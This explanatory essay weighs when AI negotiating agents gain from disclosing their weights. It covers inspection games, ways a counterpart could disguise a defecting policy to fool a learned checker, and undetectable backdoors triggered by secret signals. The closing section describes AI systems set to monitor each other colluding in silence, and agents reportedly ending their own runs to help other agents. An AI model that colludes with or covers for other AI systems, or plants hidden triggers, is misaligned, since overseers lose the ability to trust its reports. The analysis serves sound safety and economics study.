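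A supplier could use the same approach to avoid disclosing its network. The network would write a short program for a particular decision, such as whether to reserve capacity, and the supplier would disclose and run only the program. The manufacturer could then read a few dozen lines instead of billions of weights, and could not search the network for weaknesses. However, a short program can't bargain as flexibly as the network that wrote it.

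### The reader as a target

If a network does read weights, the manufacturer chooses the network's whole input, whereas a gradient attacker only alters an observation slightly.

The manufacturer can also reorder the units in a layer, which changes the file but not the policy's behavior. Suppose a crude reader accepts a file if its first unit has a larger weight than its second. A defecting policy with the weights 1 and 2 fails this test, but it passes if the manufacturer swaps the two units. A single layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,567 possible orders. The manufacturer could look for one that the supplier's reader accepts, without making its policy any less able to defect.

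If the supplier has disclosed its own weights, including the reader's, the manufacturer can run this search in private, using the reader's gradients to guide it. Even if the supplier built a reader that ignores the order of the units, the manufacturer could add units whose outputs the rest of the network multiplies by zero, and fill them with whatever numbers make the file look cooperative.

This argument is an inference from how networks fail on other kinds of input. None of the experiments above trained a network to read another network's weights and then attacked it, so they can't show how often such an attack would succeed. An attack may be harder than the argument suggests, since a reader could train on defectors that the supplier had disguised in these ways. But training on disguised defectors might not be enough, because in the Go experiments each newly hardened KataGo network lost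 to a new variation on an old attack.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Running the file avoids this problem, because a reordered defector still defects in a simulation. But the manufacturer could choose weights that behave well in nearly every situation and defect only on a secret signal. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors in two-class classifiers are impossible to detect in practice. Whoever plants the backdoor keeps a secret key that lets them slightly change any input so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

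The results depend on what the tester can see and on which problems are truly hard to compute:

| Tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to any queries it chooses | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks trained with random Fourier features | The Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard |
| All the weights and the training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Detecting sparse structure in random-looking data (sparse PCA) is hard |

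A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. In the first result, a tester without the key can't find any input on which the altered model and the original differ. The other two results apply to simple networks that rely on randomly chosen features. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor stays hidden even if the trainer reveals those numbers.

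These theorems do not directly cover the supplier's problem. A policy that either cooperates or defects also sorts its observations into two classes, so it is reasonable to infer similar results for policies, but the theorems do not prove them. The theorems that give the tester full access to the weights cover two simple kinds of network, not deep networks trained in the usual way. The theorem that covers any model assumes the tester cannot look inside, so its guarantee no longer applies once a manufacturer sends its weights. Someone who studies the file might notice the part of the network that checks for a signature.

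*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) limits how backdoors of this kind can arise. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels in its training data, by marking which inputs should trigger the hidden behavior. Training on these labeled examples is a way of learning the trigger rule, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't be installed this way.

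Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it depended on a random key that makes learning the rule a recognized hard problem, neither did better than chance.

This doesn't protect the supplier, because the manufacturer picks the weights it shows. The manufacturer can write a backdoor into them directly or choose the random numbers used in training, and Kaneko's result covers neither. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which the supplier probably wouldn't have until the manufacturer had used it.

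### What behavioral tests can still establish

A backdoor needs an input that can carry the signal, so the supplier's exposure depends on what the manufacturer's agent observes when it decides. Suppose each agent observes only the other's file and then chooses once. The supplier knows its own file, so it can run the manufacturer's agent on the exact input that agent will receive and see how likely it is to cooperate. The supplier doesn't need to search for hidden triggers, because no other input will occur. This is the simulating program's method, and it still requires a small chance of acting without simulation if both agents use it.

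The same reasoning applies when the agent's inputs are few enough to test one by one, like the 12,000 possible offers on a standard form. It fails in an open negotiation, where the signal could be an odd phrase, a delivery date, or something the manufacturer puts in a prompt it never discloses. The supplier can reduce the danger by insisting on a fixed prompt and a narrow set of inputs, if it can verify that the live agent uses them.

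Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to neutralize a backdoor without finding it, and two of them fit this situation badly. One is to train the suspect model a little further in the hope of damaging the backdoor, but a signature-based backdoor can be built to survive this. The supplier can also alter only its own copy, while the manufacturer runs the original. The other is to add random noise to the inputs, which can help if the defender knows how large the backdoor signal can be, but the manufacturer controls much of what its own agent observes.

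The remaining option is to verify the training. If both companies agree on a training procedure and draw its random numbers jointly, the manufacturer can prove that the procedure produced its file. The proof takes much more computing than the training. This approach also works best for a standard procedure, and a manufacturer that designed its own agent would have to reveal its methods or find another way to show that they are harmless.

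Ordinary tests may still be enough for many deals. The theorems describe what a capable cheat could do, but they don't estimate how often real counterparts would try. A backdoor that a company installs by training on labeled examples falls within Kaneko's result, and researchers have recovered such triggers in practice. Interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, might also reveal a policy's intentions before it acts on them. The football adversaries that read a target's activations learned to beat it faster, so the activations contain usable information about the target's behavior. However, that target was not designed to hide anything, and the manufacturer's file might be designed to do so.

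## When disclosure pays

An owner rarely knows whether a counterpart is honest or whether an attack on its own agent exists, so it has to decide based on probabilities. The small model below expresses the gain from cooperation and the loss from exploitation on the same scale. It is illustrative, and its probabilities are assumed.

Suppose that a share q of counterparts would cooperate if they could inspect the agent, and that the rest would use the weights to exploit it. Each exploiter succeeds with probability e, and if it fails, both sides defect. Without disclosure everyone defects. As before, R, P and S are the payoffs from mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating with a defector. Disclosure raises the agent's average payoff when

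q(R − P) > (1 − q) · e · (P − S)

The left side is the gain from honest counterparts, and the right side is the loss to exploiters. With the payoffs used so far (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and exploiters that always succeed (e = 1), the condition is 2q > 1 − q, so disclosure raises the expected payoff if more than a third of counterparts are honest.

Exploitation can cost much more than one point. If the supplier's agent signs away a year of capacity at a loss, S might be −20, and q then has to exceed 0.91. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, 0.51 is enough. The table gives the lowest share of honest counterparts at which disclosure breaks even:

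| Payoff when exploited | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| −5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| −20 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Hardening an agent lowers e, but the owner can't measure e against attackers the agent hasn't faced. After nine rounds of hardening, the Go network, playing with deep search, lost 4 or 5% of its games to newly trained attackers and 59% to the ninth attacker. If those rates held in a dealing with S = −20, the break-even share would be about 0.34 against the new attackers and 0.86 against the ninth.

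The inequality also assumes that an honest reader can always establish that the agent will cooperate. If the reader can do so only half the time, the gain halves and the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.50 in the mildest case (S = 0, e = 1), and from 0.51 to 0.68 when S = −20 and e = 0.1.

### One search, many victims

An exploiter also has a sum to do. It earns 5 from a successful attack and 1 from mutual defection, so success is worth 4 points. If one search works against every deployed copy of the agent and the exploiter can meet N copies, searching is worthwhile when

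4eN > cost of the search

The ring attack on KataGo used about six GPU-years of computation, which would cost about $105,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. If one point is worth $1,000 and the attack is certain to work, a manufacturer with a single contract would gain only $4,000, so it has no reason to start. An exploiter that could use the attack against 27 copies of the agent would make a profit.

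The probability e therefore depends on how often the owner uses the agent, as well as on the network. It is likely to be close to zero for an agent used in one negotiation, and much higher for the same agent used in thousands. The exploiter can also sell the attack or publish it, as happened with the ring attack.

Reuse also makes the total loss more variable. Suppose an owner makes 1,000 deals with exploiters, each with a 10% chance of losing 21 points. The average loss is 2,100 points whether or not an attack can be reused. If every deal needs its own attack, the total will stay fairly close to that figure. If a single attack works on either every deal or none, the owner has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 21,000 points, which could bankrupt a small company. Giving each customer a different network helps only if the networks differ substantially, since the patches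 that misled one robot policy also misled others fine-tuned from the same base.

Honest readers of the weights also benefit from scale, because a hundred customers can share the cost of a careful inspection that may be too expensive for one contract.

### Who turns up, and what they could already do

Disclosure can change q itself. With 100 counterparts, 60 of them honest, S = −20 and e = 0.1, the honest ones add 60 × 2 = 120 points and the exploiters take away 40 × 0.1 × 21 = 84, so the owner gains 36. But the weights may also attract exploiters that would never have dealt with the owner otherwise. Each of these brings the owner 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1 points on average, so 33 of them wipe out the gain. Each honest newcomer brings 3 points, which makes up for nearly three exploiters. An owner that posts its weights publicly has little control over this mixture, but it has more if it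 sends them only to a few partners it has checked, at least until the weights leak.

Some exploiters would succeed without the weights, so the owner shouldn't attribute those losses to disclosure. In the inequality, e should be the increase in their success rate from seeing the weights. If they succeed 50% of the time with the weights and 40% without, e is 0.1, and the threshold at S = −20 is 0.51 instead of 0.84.

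*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested how much of a hidden policy an observer can reconstruct. It used 75 programs that play five computer games, including poker and a snake game. In each of five rounds, a language model watched one of these programs play 20 opponents. The model could also write up to five opponents to provoke revealing moves. It then submitted an attempted copy of the hidden program. The twelve models and settings closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starter program and a perfect copy. A run cost between $0.06 and about $13, and the model that cost $0.06 closed 51% of the gap. Writing opponents mostly helped the stronger models.

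They then asked five models to write strategies for beating 20 of the hidden programs. The models had only the rules of the game in some runs, the reconstructed program in others, and the true source code in others. Every model won most often with the true code and least often with only the rules. The weaker models gained the most from the extra information, because the stronger ones found good strategies within a few rounds anyway.

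A supplier with a simple agent and many customers may therefore face much of the risk before it discloses anything. But these targets were programs of at most a few hundred lines that never randomized, adapted or hid their strategy. Observers would probably recover much less of a large network that reads free text, so disclosing it would reveal more.

Honest readers can also lower e by reporting the flaws they find. If five readers each have an independent 30% chance of finding and reporting a given flaw, the owner hears of it with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, about 83%. KataGo's developers learned of the ring attack from such a report. But a report helps only if the owner can still change the agent, and a reader that finds a flaw may exploit it instead of reporting it.

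### Repeated dealings, and who shows first

Companies that expect to deal with each other again may not need disclosure. Against a partner that retaliates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the chance δ that the relationship continues each year is at least one half, because 3/(1 − δ) is then at least 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Reputation alone can then bring the 2 points that disclosure is meant to bring. If three quarters of the honest counterparts would cooperate anyway, the expected gain from disclosure falls to a quarter of its size, and the share of honest counterparts needed to make disclosure worthwhile rises from one third to two thirds in the mildest case.

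Disclosure can therefore help most in one-off dealings between strangers. But an exploiter in such dealings has no future business to lose, so q is probably lower there.

In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, the inequality applies only if both sides disclose, because a conditional cooperator defects against an agent it can't check. If one side acts first and the other then keeps or breaks a promise, disclosure by the second side can be enough, because only that side needs to be trusted.

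When both sides disclose, whoever goes second can design its file after reading the other's. This brings no advantage against FairBot, but it lets the manufacturer look for a way to fool a learned checker. The companies can prevent this by first exchanging fingerprints, short codes computed from each file that would almost certainly change if a single weight changed. Each then sends its file, and the other recomputes the code to check that it matches. The fingerprint should cover the prompt too. The manufacturer could still receive the supplier's file and then refuse to send its own, so a third party may have to hold both files and release them together.

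### Repair against commitment

An owner that learns of a flaw in its policy wants to change the weights, but inspecting them is useful only if they stay the same. In the capacity game, once the manufacturer has placed its large order, the supplier can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by replacing the disclosed policy with one that stays flexible. A manufacturer that suspects this will place a small order, as if the supplier had disclosed nothing.

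If the supplier freezes its agent instead, it can't fix any flaw found during the freeze. Suppose it promises not to change the agent for 30 days, and an exploiter finds an attack after 10 days and uses it once a day. With S = −20, the supplier loses 21 points on each of the remaining 20 days, or 420 points in total, which is as much as it gains from 210 honest deals. A seven-day freeze limits the loss to 147 points, but the manufacturer then has to inspect the agent about four times as often.

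The supplier could keep the right to stop the agent but not to change it. Stopping the agent does the manufacturer little harm before it has turned other suppliers away, but as much harm as a defection afterwards. Alternatively, the agent could be split into two parts, so that the code that carries out the promise stays frozen and visible while the supplier remains free to repair the part that negotiates the price. This works only if the negotiating part can't override the promise, which ordinary software can enforce more easily than a network can.

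### Paying to read the other player

Inspection takes effort, so a reader will inspect only if it expects to gain. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can pay to learn in advance what the other will do. In its main example, Alice can let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the system is honest, each side makes $25,000. If it steals, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she declines, neither side gains or loses anything. Without inspection she declines, because Bobble would gain more by stealing than by being honest.

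Now Bobble shares code, and Alice can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and see what it will do. If Bobble were always honest, Alice would save the money and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then be tempted to steal. In the equilibrium, each side therefore randomizes just enough to keep the other indifferent. Bobble steals with probability 7%. Alice inspects five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly:

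| Choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice inspects | 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 |
| Alice trusts blindly | 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 |
| Bobble is honest | 25 |
| Bobble steals | 1/6 × 150 = 25 |

The figures are in thousands of dollars. Both sides do better than the zero they get without inspection, although there is still a second equilibrium in which Bobble mostly steals and Alice walks away. If inspection gets cheaper, Bobble steals less often (1% of the time when inspection costs $1,000), but Alice doesn't inspect more often. Alice gets all the benefit of the lower price, since Bobble averages $25,000 in either case. If inspection costs more than $20,000, it isn't worthwhile for Alice, and the better equilibrium disappears.

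Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that cheap enough inspection makes an equilibrium available that is better for both players in a broad class of trust games, where the only obstacle to cooperation is that the inspected player can't make a credible promise. Other games turn out differently:

| Game | Player that inspects | Player under inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Gains | Gains |
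| Zero-sum game | Gains or breaks even | Loses or breaks even |
| Commitment game | Can lose | Can gain |
| Password game | Loses | Loses |

When neither player can inspect the other in the commitment game, the would-be inspector gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the other player knows that it will be read, it can commit to an action that is worse for both unless the inspector adapts. The inspector's best reply then leaves it with only 1 and gives the other player 2. Free inspection adds this outcome as a second equilibrium, and paying the inspector to look makes it the only one. A counterpart may therefore have good reason to refuse a file that the owner offers for free.

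In the password game, both players can lose if one can simulate the other. Two partners can start a business worth 100 to each. The first then protects the profits with a four-letter password, and the second could steal them by guessing it. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk of jail, so they start the business. But if the second partner can simulate the first's choice of password, it will steal the money. The first foresees this and never starts the business.

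Bargaining over a price resembles the commitment game. Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer would have settled at 80 without disclosure. If the supplier discloses an agent that refuses anything below 90, and the manufacturer believes it will refuse, the manufacturer does best to pay 90, because a profit of 10 is better than none. The supplier then gains 10 points from disclosure. If the agent instead accepts any offer above its floor of 60, the manufacturer offers 61 and the supplier loses 19. The agent that holds out for 90 gets no deal if the manufacturer has disclosed an agent that never pays more than 70. The analysis of simulation games leaves out such standoffs because it assumes that the inspecting player always makes its best reply.

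It also assumes that the inspector learns the exact action, including the result of any random draw. A weights file without the random numbers reveals only probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show that this difference can remove the benefit of inspection. In their trust game, cooperation earns each player 20, and a defector takes 100 from the player that trusted it. If the inspected player replaces an agent that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, the inspector will still trust it. The player can keep lowering the rate to just above 83.3%, where trusting earns the inspector 20 × 0.833 − 100 × 0.167, or about zero. That no longer covers the cost of inspecting, so the inspector stops, and the only equilibrium is again to walk away. They prove that inspection of this kind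 is useless in every game where the inspected agent can respond to what the inspector does.

Disclosure also helps if the inspector can choose how much to trust the agent. Suppose she can also make a smaller investment that earns each player 10 if the agent cooperates, while she loses only 25 if it defects. If the agent cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she has a reason to choose the smaller investment, which also earns the agent's owner less. The owner therefore has a reason to keep cooperation above 88%, where full trust still earns the inspector almost 6 on average. Both players profit if inspection is cheap.

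A supplier that wants its promise believed could instead disclose an agent that doesn't randomize over whether to keep the promise. The weights then reveal the exact action, as in the original trust game. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the agent should randomize and keep its draws secret. Secret draws also help in the password game, where a partner that picks its password with random numbers the other can't reproduce could disclose its policy without disclosing the password. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, players are better off when they can read only the probabilities than when they can read the exact action.

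Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues also show that deciding whether inspection adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every large game.

### Firms that publish the rules they judge by

Banks and employers that use algorithms to sort applicants face a related choice, and most keep the algorithms secret for fear that applicants will game them. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models an employer that judges applicants on two kinds of feature. One kind, such as education, makes someone a better worker. The other, such as wearing glasses, has no effect on the work but may be more common among good applicants.

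While an employer keeps its hiring algorithm secret, good applicants benefit from wearing glasses, which the algorithm rewards, and can study less. When the employer publishes the algorithm, everyone puts on glasses, so glasses no longer help the employer identify good applicants. Good applicants then have to study to stand out, which is what the employer wanted. Publishing can therefore benefit the employer because applicants game the algorithm. The applicants may end up worse off, since studying takes effort. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that the model leaves out privacy and competition, two of the main reasons a firm might keep its algorithm secret.

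The supplier's agent may likewise judge buyers by their payment record and by polite, formal writing. If it publishes both criteria, every exploiter will write formally, and honest buyers will have to prove themselves by paying on time. But the argument holds only if one of the criteria takes effort to fake. Attacking a neural network may not take that effort, since the right odd phrase could make the agent cooperate with anyone.

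Secrecy can increase a firm's errors because people guess wrong about hidden rules. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as this increase when the firm hides a rule it had already adjusted for gaming. They prove that small errors in people's guesses can lead to large errors for the firm.

For example, suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true score of at least 60. It knows that applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points, so it sets the cutoff at 70. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it. Suppose instead that it keeps the cutoff secret, and applicants wrongly infer from their friends' results that it is 69. Those between 60 and 69 raise their scores only to 69, and those between 69 and 70 see no need to adjust, so the bank rejects every good applicant with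 a true score below 70. If they had guessed 71, the bank would have lost only those between 60 and 61. In other cases secrecy helps the firm, so the price of opacity can be negative.

An agent that cooperates only on certain conditions can turn away willing partners if it keeps those conditions private. For example, a supplier might reserve capacity only for buyers that commit at least 70% of their purchases. If an honest manufacturer doesn't know this and offers 69%, the supplier will treat it as a defector. The supplier can avoid this by publishing the condition and keeping the rest of its policy private.

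*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies such partial releases, in which a firm truthfully announces a set of rules that includes the one it uses. For example, an employer might tell candidates that the interview will cover two particular topics. In an example with invented numbers, a supplier will ask for one of four documents, such as audited accounts or a bank guarantee, and buyers consider all four equally likely. Being accepted is worth 1 to a buyer. An honest buyer can prepare any document for 0.3, and a dishonest one can forge it for 0.6.

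| The supplier reveals | Value of having each possible document ready | Honest buyer (0.3 each) | Dishonest buyer (0.6 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | Doesn't prepare | Doesn't forge |
| That it is one of two | 0.5 | Prepares both, accepted | Doesn't forge |
| Which document it is | 1 | Prepares it, accepted | Forges it, accepted |

Only the partial release lets the honest buyer in and keeps the dishonest one out. Cohen and colleagues show that finding the best release is computationally hard when people's prior beliefs can take any form, but tractable in simpler cases. Even a small release can do harm. Fenaux and colleagues found that revealing only whether an image classifier is defended slightly raised its error rate in most of their tests.

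### Everything, part or nothing

These results suggest a different default for each kind of dealing:

| Dealing | Disclose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum contest | Nothing | No cooperation to gain, so R − P is zero |
| Trust: the counterpart acts first and relies on the agent's promise | Everything that governs the promise | Both sides can gain, if the agent doesn't randomize and its inputs are few enough to check |
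| One-off Prisoner's Dilemma | Everything, if both sides do and q is above the threshold | Neither side can safely cooperate with a policy it can't check |
| Bargaining over a price | Part: conditions, promises and any firm limits | The rest helps the counterpart find the agent's lowest price |

The owner should override the default when it could lose more from being exploited once than it could gain from years of cooperation, because q then has to be close to 1 even for a trusting relationship. If a short agreement or a good reputation already secures cooperation, disclosing nothing is better in every row. An owner that wants to show less than the full file can wrap its private network in a short, readable program that enforces the promise, or supply a cryptographic proof that the hidden weights have a stated property.

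Whether the supplier should disclose its weights to the manufacturer by default depends on which part of the deal is in doubt. The manufacturer has to trust the supplier's promise to reserve capacity, so it has good reason to want to check that promise. The two sides bargain over the price. If one network handles both, disclosing it to support the promise also reveals how the supplier bargains, which is a reason to build two agents, or one agent and a fixed contract.

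### Cooperation at someone else's expense

These calculations count only the two sides' payoffs, but their cooperation can harm others. Suppose two suppliers can each make the part for 60 and compete for the manufacturer's order. Competition should push the price down toward 60. If they can read each other's agents, each can check that the other will hold out for 95 and undercut only in retaliation, and the manufacturer pays up to 35 more per part. Duclaux and colleagues worry about the same effect among AI systems whose developers set them to check one another's work. Each system may be tempted to report the other, but if each can tell that the other will stay silent, they may both stay silent. They point to reports about the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face, during which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to obtain information for other agents. Since more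 transparency led to more cooperation in their experiments, they suggest that designers control how much such agents can learn about each other. An overseer that relies on two agents to compete, or to report each other, should therefore treat an exchange of weights between them as a risk even when both owners would gain from it.
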